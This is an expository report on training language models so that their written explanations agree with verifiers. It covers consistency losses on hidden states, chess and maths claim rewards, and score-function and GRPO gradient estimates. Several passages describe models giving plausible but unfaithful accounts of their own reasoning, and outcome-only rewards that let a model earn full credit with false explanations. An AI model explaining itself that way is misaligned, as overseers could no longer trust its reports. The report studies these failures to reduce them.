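# Training Explanations to Match Verified Facts: Objectives That Score the Generated Text

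## What it means to check an explanation against a verifier

Large language models can write out reasons for their answers, and a program can check some of what they write. It can test whether a proof holds, whether a source supports a claim, or whether code is as slow as its description suggests. Since 2016, researchers have tried to build such checks into training so that models learn to write explanations that pass them.

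Matching explanations to verified facts takes special effort because a model can state a fact correctly in a tag and still contradict it in prose. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, gave a language model the code for selection sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item and moving it into place. The model correctly tagged the running time as O(n²), meaning that it grows with the square of the list's length. The accompanying prose was fluent but described a different program, one that "computes the sum of a list" in O(n) time, or time proportional to the list's length.

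The same network produced the tag and the prose from the same code. Knowing how a language model turns its internal numbers into words helps explain how one can be right and the other wrong.

### From hidden states to words

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, every layer of the network computes a vector, a long list of numbers called a hidden state or activation. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, each of the 126 layers computes 16,384 numbers per token, according to the textbook's chapter *Transformers*.

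To predict the next token, the model takes the last layer's vector at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix. The result is one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores u into probabilities that add up to one:

p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of turning scores into probabilities, using a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

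Decoding uses the model's probabilities to pick an actual token. The software can always take the most likely token (greedy decoding) or, more commonly, draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. A fifty-token explanation therefore takes fifty choices, each of which depends on the choices before it.

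A model's hidden states can contain a fact that never appears in the text it generates. The fact has to shift the token scores enough to change which token is chosen, and the network's design doesn't guarantee this. Early tokens also constrain later ones. For example, once a text begins "Computes the sum", most of its likely continuations are about sums.

Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine all these computations. It needs a loss, a single number that is low when the output is what the trainers want and high when it is not. The usual loss for a language model is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. In the toy example, the loss is about 0.82 if that token is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". The training program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a tiny change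 in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game that Claude Shannon used to study English. The player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and learns the right answer after every miss, so each guess starts from the true text, whatever the player guessed before. In language model training, this is called teacher forcing. The model trains on a given reference text and never on text it has sampled itself, so its own choice of words doesn't affect the loss.

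### Verifiers

A verifier is a procedure outside the model that checks a statement or returns the true value the statement should match. Ananthula and Kumarappan use the term only for checkable computations. They exclude models of human preference, which score how much people would like a text.

The clearest example of a verifier is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it with an error. For the theorem that "p and q" holds whenever p and q each hold, Lean accepts a proof that combines the two assumptions and rejects one that gives only p. A game engine returns a number instead. KataGo, a very strong program for the board game Go, put Black's chance of winning at 29.2% in one opening position that Ananthula and Kumarappan used. A fact-checking pipeline splits a passage into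 separate claims, looks for evidence on each, and labels each claim as supported or not. The model under study can also serve as the verifier. Researchers change the part of the input that the explanation points to, run the model again, and check whether its answer changes.

These verdicts deserve different amounts of trust. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, but an English paraphrase of it may still be inaccurate. KataGo's win rate is an estimate, and a fact-checking pipeline can miss a crucial document. Reruns have a less obvious weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model may give different outputs for the same input, and that a change as small as a deleted comma can alter its prediction. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the edited feature mattered, unless we also know how often the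 answer changes when the input is identical or trivially edited.

The statement must also be in a form the verifier can process. One such form is an inline claim, a short structured statement placed in the output for a program to check. The O(n²) tag on the selection-sort code was an inline claim, but the sentence about summing a list was ordinary prose, and the training did not reward the model for making that sentence agree with the tag.

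### Correct, faithful and plausible

An explanation is correct if its statements agree with the verifier, faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer, and plausible if readers find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that much of the literature conflated faithfulness with plausibility, and argued for separating them. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this situation.

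An addition problem shows how the three properties can differ. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model was asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, and it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The description is plausible, and a calculator will confirm each step, but the model did not find the answer that way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it adds using two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that determines its last digit exactly.

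An explanation can also be faithful but reach a false conclusion. Suppose a model answers 85 because it fails to carry, and writes "5 in the ones, and 3 plus 5 is 8 in the tens, so 85". Herrewijnen and colleagues note more generally that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation. A verifier that checks only arithmetic will penalise this accurate account of the mistake and reward a description of the correct method, even though the model didn't use it. Training for correctness can therefore work against faithfulness in the cases where the model errs.

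Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a lay reader may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms in which a doctor would spot the flaw. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write faithful explanations by hand for a model to imitate. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since it approximates the process it describes and loses information, so they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

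Researchers in the field use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Ananthula and Kumarappan call the selection-sort prose unfaithful, meaning that the prose and the tag describe different algorithms, and they explicitly set aside the stronger causal sense. Under the definitions here, the prose is incorrect.

### Four kinds of fact

Whether the carry-the-1 explanation counts as correct depends on which fact the verifier checks it against. The explanation is correct as arithmetic but wrong as a report on the model's inner workings. A verifier can check an explanation against four main kinds of fact: facts about the world, the input, the model's behaviour, or the model's internal state.

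A better explanation of the selection-sort code is "This runs in O(n²) time because it has one loop nested inside another." It relies on the general fact that two nested loops which each run about n times take on the order of n² steps. It also claims that this particular code contains nested loops, which a program can confirm by parsing the code. Both claims are true, but the model may have recognised the function's name and recalled the textbook answer without using the loops at all. One could test the model's behaviour by removing the inner loop, keeping the name, and checking whether the model still answers O(n²). One could also test its internal state by looking in the activations for a representation of the nested loops and checking whether it contributed to the answer.

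Checks on behaviour often use a simulator, a person or machine that tries to predict the model's answers from its explanations. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a second language model for this role. The simulator tries to predict the first model's answer, whether right or wrong, so an explanation of a mistake can score well if it helps the simulator predict that mistake. In principle, this removes the bias against honest accounts of errors. A good score still doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can help predict what a model will do without describing how the model does it.

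*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations of internal state by having one model describe an activation in words and another rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the better the description scores. But scoring well against the activation does not ensure that a description is accurate about other facts, such as what the input says. When the input mentions a royal dynasty, for instance, the description may name a particular king who never appears in the text.

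The report orders the cases by this distinction. After the selection-sort experiment, it covers cases about facts outside the model, concerning the input and the world, and then cases about the model itself, first its behaviour and then its internal state.

### What human-written explanations teach

The obvious way to get good explanations is to collect some from people and train on them. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, write out the standard objective. Given inputs x, correct answers y and human explanations e, training maximises

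∏ p(y_i, e_i | x_i),

the probability the model assigns to the human answers and explanations together. One of their datasets, e-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. "A vehicle is crossing a river" follows from "A land rover is being driven across a river", and the explanation is that a land rover is a vehicle.

This formula does not include a verifier. The loss rewards the model for predicting each token of the reference text, regardless of which tokens carry the facts. If a thirty-token explanation gives the running time in a single token, a model can greatly reduce its average loss by predicting the other twenty-nine well while still preferring the wrong running time. A model that had learned the distribution of accurate explanations perfectly would write accurate ones, but real models fall short of that, and the loss does not distinguish errors of style from errors of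 fact. The references also have faults. Hase and colleagues show an example from a commonsense dataset in which the question asks when people buy more products. The right answer is "economic boom", but the human explanation is only "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options.

Teacher forcing adds another gap because the model trains on human text but must later continue from its own. Jang and Lukasiewicz measured a related effect in systems where one model writes an explanation and a second reads it and picks the answer. On one version of CoS-E, a commonsense dataset, the second model answered 46.9% of questions correctly after training on human explanations and 55.9% after training on explanations written by the first model. On e-SNLI the gain was about one point, from 89.2% to 90.3%. The effect of the mismatch varies, but a model's explanations are not interchangeable with the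 human ones it learned from.

Imitating human explanations does less for faithfulness than for correctness, because even perfect imitation would not make an explanation faithful. The people who wrote the explanations were giving their own reasons for the right answer and knew nothing about the computation inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg use this set-up to illustrate plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. Anthropic suggests that the carry-the-1 answer has the same cause. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, while it had to find its own way of doing the sums.

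Researchers have often scored generated explanations by their overlap in wording with human ones, using measures such as BLEU. Hase and colleagues point out that this can reward explanations that do not support the model's answer. If the right answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation that argues for A will resemble the human reference more closely than one that argues for B, and so score higher.

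Imitation teaches a model to sound like a person explaining, which is most of what makes an explanation plausible. Later stages of training do not obviously make its explanations true. Preference alignment trains the model to produce responses that people, or another model, chose over alternatives, and they may choose a convincing explanation even if it is false. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a verifier, but Ananthula and Kumarappan observe that such tools usually check only the outcome. A model can then earn full reward for a right answer with a false explanation. To score the explanation itself, the verifier has to check text the model has written. Training then has to use the result to update the weights, even though ordinary gradients do not pass through sampled words.

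## A loss on hidden states that left the text wrong

The selection-sort explanation comes from a test of verifier-coupled reasoning, a method from Ananthula and Kumarappan. They trained the model's hidden states over the explanation to predict the verifier's output, rather than scoring the text itself. After training, a simple classifier could read the verifier's answer from those hidden states almost perfectly, but the explanations were still wrong.

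### The consistency loss

Each training example is a single sequence with three parts, separated by marker tokens: a context x, a rationale r and an inline claim c. In the code experiment, x is a short program, r is English text in the place where an explanation belongs, and c is a set of tags such as O(n²). The verifier V supplies the correct value, y = V(x).

The training program averages the hidden states h_i over the rationale, where S is the set of rationale positions:

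z = (1/|S|) Σ_{i ∈ S} h_i

A single linear layer, the consistency head, turns this average into one score for each possible label, such as each complexity class. The consistency loss, L_cons, is low when the head gives the verifier's label a high probability. The full training objective is

L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, L_claim trains the inline claim where the experiment uses one, and the two λs weight the extra terms. Ananthula and Kumarappan call the head's accuracy "coupling", and it measures decodability. Researchers normally fit such a classifier, known as a probe, to a finished model without changing the model. Here, however, the gradient flows from the head back into the model and changes the hidden states so that the label becomes easy to decode.

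Because training uses teacher forcing, L_cons acts only on the hidden states the model computes from the dataset's rationales. The models are small: transformers of two to four layers, and GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

### What the head learned to read

In *LeanCheck*, the simplest of the tests with a real verifier, the head predicts whether Lean accepts a proof. The 1,000 training examples each contain a theorem, a candidate proof, an English rationale and an inline claim. Nearly half of the proofs contain a deliberate error, such as citing the rule that a · b = b · a to prove that a + b = b + a. The head was right on 100% of the evaluation examples with the consistency loss and on about 50%, the same as guessing, without it.

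Ananthula and Kumarappan then swapped the rationales, pairing good proofs with explanations of why a proof fails and broken proofs with approving rationales. The predictions of a head trained on the rationale always matched the rationale, while those of a head trained on the proof's hidden states always matched the proof. The rationale head therefore labels a broken proof valid when the accompanying rationale is approving, because it decodes the verdict expressed in the text. This is easy here because the rationales come from a pool of about sixty stock sentences. The proof head's task was harder, although the proofs came from only six theorem templates.

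The Go experiment replaced the yes-or-no verdict with ten ranges of KataGo's win rate. The head picked the right range for 81.1% of positions, against 25.1% without the consistency loss. Again the text made the task easier. The templates that generated the commentary took KataGo's win probability as an input, so the head could recover much of the answer from the wording.

The low baseline scores also reveal little about what the baselines' hidden states contain, because the classifiers reading them were untrained. The Go baselines passed no gradient to the win-rate classifier, and the *LeanCheck* baselines set the classifier's weight in the loss to zero. One Go baseline chose the right range only 1.6% of the time, when guessing at random among the ten ranges would give about 10%. Testing whether the baselines' hidden states lacked the information would require fitting a new classifier to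 them, which Ananthula and Kumarappan do not report doing. Their loss does produce decodable labels, but it is unclear how much of that information the hidden states would have contained without it.

The position of the averaged span matters too. In a test on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, each sequence gives evidence, then a claim, then a label for whether the evidence supports the claim. A head that averaged over the evidence alone reached only about 44% accuracy, although the model produced the right label about 81% of the time. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute this to how hard it is to extract the signal from evidence. There is probably also a simpler cause. A left-to-right model computes its hidden states for the evidence before it reaches the claim, so those states cannot reflect how the two relate.

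Activation patching provides stronger evidence that the loss does something useful. In this method, researchers copy hidden states from one run of a model into another and watch the output. Ananthula and Kumarappan used a two-layer model on a synthetic task, copying the rationale's hidden states from one example into a run on a different example. In models trained with the consistency loss, the claim followed the copied states in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% in the baseline, so the rationale's hidden states were helping to determine the claim. But the claim in this task was a single token, and the experiment did not test whether these states would also help determine a paragraph.

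### Correct tags, wrong prose

The code experiment did require a paragraph. It used 3,000 synthetic examples made from 60 program templates. Each program was labeled for twelve properties, including time complexity, loop structure and whether it modifies its input. The heads averaged 98.6% accuracy across the twelve properties with the consistency loss and 28.6% without it. The gap was largest for detailed properties. Accuracy on a program's key operation, such as comparison or hashing, was 99.8% with the loss and 9.6% without. On the yes-or-no question of whether the program modifies its input, accuracy was already 77.4% without the loss.

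At first the generated text looked like gibberish, with words run together and hardly any valid tags. The cause was the custom word-level tokenizer that Ananthula and Kumarappan used to turn the model's output back into text. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2's standard subword tokenizer and withdrew the earlier figures on text quality. The new text was fluent and not repetitive, and 98.3% of its tags were correct.

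The generated explanations still described the wrong programs. For a function that tests whether a number is prime, the model generated a description of recursive binary search. For a Caesar cipher, which encrypts text by shifting each letter along the alphabet, it generated a description of how to find the longest palindrome in a string. Only about 18% of the explanations gave the correct time complexity, compared with 33% expected from a random choice among the three classes. In a manual review of 20 explanations from each version of the training, none was fully correct. This review is weaker evidence than the 18% because it used output from the earlier tokenizer, but the subword run gives no reason to expect a better result.

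The consistency loss made no visible difference to any of this. With the pretrained model, the tags were 98.3% correct with or without the loss. The wording overlapped with the reference explanations about as much with the loss (BLEU-1 of 0.294) as without it (0.296). The model had learned to write correct tags from training on correct tags.

Ananthula and Kumarappan ran two controls to test whether a better model or a heavier loss would help. In one, they compared a pretrained GPT-2 with an identical network trained from scratch, using three random seeds for each. Both reached 100% coupling, and their explanations had similarly low overlap with the references (0.191 and 0.183). This shows that pretraining did not help at this size. It does not establish their broader conclusion that the gap is independent of the model's capacity, since both networks have 124 million parameters.

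In the other control, they raised λ_cons from 1 to 10,000. Coupling stayed at 100%, overlap with the references stayed between 0.200 and 0.219, and the share of correct statements in the prose varied between 20% and 30% with no trend.

### The explanations were wrong in the training data

The training data explains these results more simply than any limit of the consistency loss would. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained the model on code paired with explanations of other code, and they acknowledge that the prose is therefore wrong "partly by training-data design". For example, a prime-number test might be paired with an account of binary search, so a model that minimised L_LM perfectly would write false explanations.

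If the training text deliberately describes a different program, it is not surprising that the score on time complexity was below chance or that pretraining did not help. A better language model would only learn the mismatched pairs sooner. The pretrained network did learn faster, with a next-token loss of 1.19 after one epoch (one pass through the data), compared with 2.59 for the network trained from scratch.

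The experiment shows that a consistency loss cannot correct an explanation when the rest of the training teaches the model to get it wrong. It does not show that the loss spoils good explanations, or that a model trained on true ones would write explanations that disagree with its tags. The dataset's templates also generated true explanations, so Ananthula and Kumarappan could have trained on correctly matched pairs for comparison, but they do not report such a run. They argue that their structural point survives this caveat, and in a limited form it does. Training drove the consistency loss almost to zero while the explanations stayed false, so a low consistency loss does not guarantee correct text.

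Other researchers have found that models can encode facts they fail to express even when nobody has trained them on mismatched text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could classify the capabilities a query requires, using three labels per query. In 29.6% of 920 queries, a probe on the hidden states got all three labels right and the model's written answer did not. The reverse happened in 3.6%. The comparison favours the probe, which was fitted to this task, while the model saw only four worked examples. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a more extreme case, where a model's internal scores rank the right answer to a question perfectly but the model almost never produces it, even over many samples. Such gaps evidently exist, but the code experiment gives little evidence of how common they are.

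### Whether the loss can affect the text at all

Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that a loss on the representation has "no lever on generation", which is wrong if taken literally. The consistency head and the word predictions depend on the same network weights, so when L_cons changes those weights, it also changes the token scores.

In *LeanCheck*, adding a consistency loss on hidden states changed what the model emitted. The model emitted the right verdict 52.5% of the time without the loss and 64.0%, 91.5% or 99.0% of the time with it, depending on which span the head averaged over. Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with the verifier, because training the head on random labels also raised the figure, to 77.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run and 200 test examples.

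L_cons does not favor true text over false text. Suppose the dataset pairs selection sort with the sentence about summing a list. L_cons falls when the head can recover O(n²) from the hidden states over that sentence. The hidden states can hold this information because every token in the explanation can attend to the code before it. L_cons can therefore fall without any change to the sentence, which L_LM trains the model to reproduce.

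The loss also stops having much effect early in training. Its gradient on the head's score for the correct label is p − 1, where p is the probability the head gives that label, so the gradient nearly vanishes once p is close to 1. In the code experiment this happened within the first of twenty epochs, and for the remaining epochs L_LM was in effect training the model alone. Raising λ_cons mostly makes the gradient vanish sooner, and after that it only scales a number close to zero.

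A fact can also sit in the hidden states in a form that the choice of words does not use. To choose between two tokens a and b, a model compares their scores, which comes down to the sign of

m = (w_a − w_b) · h

where h is the final hidden state and w_a and w_b are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens. The choice depends on one direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and on which side of zero the result falls. A probe can use any direction and set its own threshold.

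Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured where the information gets lost. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference m between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with a score of 0.89. The model still always answered yes because the threshold on m was far off. Correcting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

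A repair that simple is possible when the answer is one word, but it is less promising for explanations, where the model has to choose each token in turn. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, increased a model's support for the first token of the right answer when it had been answering wrongly. In most of the models they studied, this recovered the first token in the majority of cases, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Villuri and colleagues also warn against reading too much into probes on freely written answers, where ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did.

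To bring their loss closer to the generated text, Ananthula and Kumarappan tried a variant in which the head received the model's output probabilities at each position of the explanation instead of its hidden states. With three properties per program, coupling fell to 0.697, and a manual review of 20 explanations found none correct. With twelve properties, coupling fell to 0.550, about the same as for a head trained on random labels (0.562). They did not repeat this variant with the subword tokenizer, so there is no reliable measure of how well its prose read, but nothing suggests an improvement.

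The variant failed even though its gradient reaches the token probabilities, so a missing path to the output cannot be the whole problem. The head can learn any code that links probabilities to labels. For example, a slight rise in the probability of an irrelevant word could stand for O(n²), even if the text contains neither that word nor a true statement about complexity. When Ananthula and Kumarappan also removed the imitation loss, L_LM, from the explanation, the model stopped producing readable text because nothing else had kept it in English.

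Hidden states can still help train a model's text if they are used to grade what the model has written. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes on hidden states to score a model's attempts to correct its own hallucinations, then used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. These rewards train the model to favor some corrections over others. L_cons doesn't train this kind of preference, because it never compares two explanations that the model might write.

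### Rewarding the tag or rewarding the prose

Ananthula and Kumarappan reach a similar diagnosis and propose reinforcement learning. The model would write a rationale and an inline claim, and would be rewarded according to the verifier's score for the claim. This objective does act on sampled output, but it scores only the claims, which were already about 98% correct in the code experiment, and not the prose, which was wrong.

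Suppose the model writes two outputs for selection sort. One says that the code has a loop nested inside another, and the other says that it computes the sum of a list. Both end with the tag O(n²). If the reward is V(c), which depends only on the claim, both outputs earn the full reward. A method that compares the rewards of several outputs for the same program would not favor either one. The tag reward could correct the remaining 2% of tags, but it would not correct errors in the prose.

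To tie the tag to the explanation, Ananthula and Kumarappan built a version that blocks the claim tokens from attending to the code, so that all their information has to pass through the explanation. That information passes through the explanation's hidden states, which can carry the complexity class whatever the words are. In the three-property experiment, 80% of this version's tags were correct, but none of the 20 explanations they reviewed was correct.

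Their preliminary work on reinforcement learning has the same weakness. They took 1,373 samples from OpenAI's o4-mini on 70 Go positions and graded them against KataGo. The grade depended on the recommended move, the predicted continuation, the estimates of win rate and score, and the format, but not on whether the commentary matched the board. On a board with only four stones, the commentary got the stones' colours and positions wrong. They report no training run, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of their proposal on the code task.

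Work on verifiable rewards often deliberately scores only the checkable parts of an output and not the prose. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) rewards an AI agent for intermediate products that pass a check, "without evaluating the full reasoning narrative". *VeriLogic* (2026) has a model argue both for and against a proposition and write a formal proof for each side, and its training signal distinguishes between the two lines of reasoning. Checking the formal proofs is a large improvement over checking only the final answer, but the checker does not test the English around them.

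To reward the prose, a program has to extract a statement from it. *OS-Oracle* (2025) uses a simple form of this to train a critic model, which gives a written reason and a yes-or-no verdict on whether an action on a computer screen is right. A set of rules, with a language model as backup, determines which verdict the reason supports. Training rewards the critic if this matches the verdict it gave, and again if the verdict it gave is correct. Together, these rewards penalise a reason that argues for the wrong conclusion, but not one that reaches the right conclusion from false observations.

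The closest thing to a full test came out a month before *Decodable but Not Faithful*. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to choose chess moves and rewarded the factual claims in their written analysis. They first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 synthetic analyses with a fixed pattern of sentences, such as "It captures the pawn on f4" or a statement that Black's win rate is about 87%. The fixed wording allows a short program to find each claim. The program then compares it with the rules of chess or with Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The total reward is

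R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σ_k w_k r_k

where R_form covers the format, R_acc the quality of the chosen move, and each r_k the correctness of one type of claim, with weight w_k. A claimed win rate within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's earns 1, and the reward falls in a straight line to 0 at a difference of 10 points. If Stockfish gives 87% and the model writes 82%, the claim earns about 0.5. A missing claim earns nothing, so the model cannot escape the check by staying vague.

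Kim and colleagues compared three stages of training on two models:

| Model and training | Best move found | Chosen move has the highest win rate in the model's own analysis | Captures described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 61.5% |
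| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 46.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% | 52.3% |

Rewarding only the move made both models much better at chess but made their explanations worse. Adding the reward for claims kept the playing strength and made the explanations better than they had been before training. Part of the decline under the move-only reward probably came from omitted win rates rather than wrong ones, since Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points and observed that these models often left win rates out.

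They found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a much smaller model. With a reward for the final answer only, 65.8% of the written arithmetic steps were correct. Adding rewards for the steps and for agreement between the reasoning and the answer raised this to 90.5%, with about the same accuracy on the final answers. Rewarding the arithmetic alone gave 90.6% correct steps but left agreement at 81.7%, about the same as after imitation. Rewarding agreement alone raised agreement to 86.5% and correct steps to 86.3%. So rewarding one property of the text can improve another, but in these results each property did best when it was rewarded directly.

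The rewarded analyses also had more influence on the model's choices. When Kim and colleagues altered the win rates in a written analysis so that a different move had the highest one, the final move changed in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model rewarded only for its moves. This is some evidence of faithfulness, which the code experiment did not test. But the reward partly produced this result directly, because one of the scored items was whether the model picked the move with the highest win rate in its own analysis.

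Their success depends on how little the prose can vary. Sentences in a fixed pattern are nearly inline claims themselves, and the checker covers most of their content. An ordinary explanation of selection sort could describe the nested loops in dozens of ways and add remarks about memory use or typical applications that no rule covers. Any sentence the parser does not recognise goes unscored, so the model can be as wrong there as it was about summing a list.

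## Why gradients stop at a sampled word, and the ways around it

Rewarding the prose, as the chess experiment did, means scoring words that the model has chosen, and gradients can't pass through that choice. In ordinary gradient descent, a slight change to a weight slightly changes the hidden states, then the token scores, then the loss. When a word is sampled, this chain breaks between the token scores and the chosen word.

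Suppose a model is explaining selection sort and has only the running time left to write. It writes "O(n²)" with probability 0.18, roughly how often the explanations in the code experiment gave the right complexity, and "O(n)" otherwise. A program finds the running time in the sentence and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### A reward that stays flat and then jumps

With greedy decoding, the model outputs "O(n)" because it is the more likely option. If training raises the probability of "O(n²)" from 0.18 to 0.19, the model still outputs "O(n)" and the reward is still 0. The output changes only when that probability passes 0.5, and the reward then jumps to 1. The derivative of the reward is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at it, so it gives no direction in which to move the weights.

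Sampling does not solve this by itself. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "O(n²)" if the number is below that answer's probability, say 0.18. If it draws 0.6, it writes "O(n)" whether the probability is 0.18 or 0.19. For any given draw, the reward is again flat except for a single jump.

Many verifiers have no useful derivative either. Lean accepts or rejects a string of symbols, and a symbol can't be changed by 1% toward another. A web search has the same limitation. A neural network verifier has derivatives, but only with respect to the vectors it computes from its input, and the sampled word that determines those vectors is already fixed.

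The average reward over many draws does change smoothly. In the example it is 0.18, the probability of being right, and would rise to 0.19 if that probability did. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states the general rule that when a verifier either accepts or rejects, the expected reward is the probability of acceptance. Training can follow the gradient of this average if that gradient can be estimated from sampled texts.

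### Estimating the gradient from samples

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and R(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is

E[R] = Σ_y p(y) R(y)

Only p(y) depends on the weights, so the gradient, written ∇, is

∇E[R] = Σ_y R(y) ∇p(y)

No computer can evaluate this sum directly, because it runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ texts of fifty tokens. But the gradient of log p is ∇p / p, which means that ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y). Substituting this gives

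∇E[R] = Σ_y p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y) = E[R ∇log p]

The right-hand side, known as the score-function gradient or REINFORCE, is an average over texts that the model samples. The training program samples a text, obtains its reward, and computes the gradient of the text's log-probability as in teacher forcing, with the model's own text as the reference. It then multiplies that gradient by the reward. The verifier only has to return a number. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) used this method to train a model to generate explanations of bird photographs, apparently the method's first use on explanations.

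The derivation assumes that the reward for a given text doesn't depend on the model's weights, which is true when Lean is the verifier. If the verifier is the model being trained, as it can be in tests of the model's behaviour, the exact gradient has an extra term, E[∇R].

In the running example, let θ be the difference between the scores of the two options, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.82 for the right answer and −p = −0.18 for the wrong one. Multiplying by the reward gives an estimate of 0.82 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. The average estimate is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148, which equals the gradient of the expected reward. Adding 0.148 to θ would raise the probability of the right answer from 0.18 to about 0.20.

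However, no single sample gives the gradient of 0.148. The estimate is 0 in 82% of draws and more than five times the gradient in the rest. Its variance is 0.099, and its standard deviation is 0.315, over twice the gradient. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient would require averaging about 456 samples for this one choice between two options.

### Baselines

Subtracting a constant b from the reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. The constant contributes E[b ∇log p] = b Σ_y ∇p(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add to one. This holds as long as b does not depend on the text whose reward it is subtracted from.

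Setting the baseline b to the average reward, 0.18, gives an estimate of 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.672 for a right answer and (−0.18) × (−0.18) = 0.032 for a wrong one. The average is still 0.148, but the variance falls to 0.060, so 278 samples give the same precision as 456 did without a baseline. Wrong answers now contribute too, because sampling one slightly lowers its probability. In this toy case a baseline of 0.82 would remove the variance, because either answer would then give 0.148. No single baseline can do that in general for long texts with a whole vocabulary, and the average reward is the usual choice.

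In practice, trainers have to estimate the average reward for each prompt or use a substitute. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) uses the reward of the model's greedy caption for the same image as the substitute. A sampled caption then gains probability only if it earns a higher reward than this default caption.

### GRPO and its silent groups

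GRPO, now a very common method for training on verifiable rewards, samples a group of G texts for each prompt and compares them with one another. Each text gets an advantage,

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage takes the place of the reward in the score-function gradient. If one of eight texts is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

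Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what this does when rewards are 0 or 1. Leaving aside the KL penalty and the limits GRPO puts on the size of each step, the update for a prompt with k right texts is exactly

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients of log-probability for the right and wrong texts. The update therefore moves the model towards the right texts and away from the wrong ones, by an amount that depends on how evenly the group is split between the two.

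In the running example s̄₊ − s̄₋ equals 1, so a group with one right text in eight gives an update of 0.331. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the update is 0.316, more than twice the gradient of the expected reward. A lower learning rate would not fix this, because the excess differs between prompts. Dividing by σ gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, and its average update in the example is 0.129. This is seven eighths of the true gradient, and that factor is the same for every prompt. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that the unnormalised estimator, with a suitable baseline, is unbiased for expected accuracy if the texts come from the current model and the KL penalty and step limits are ignored.

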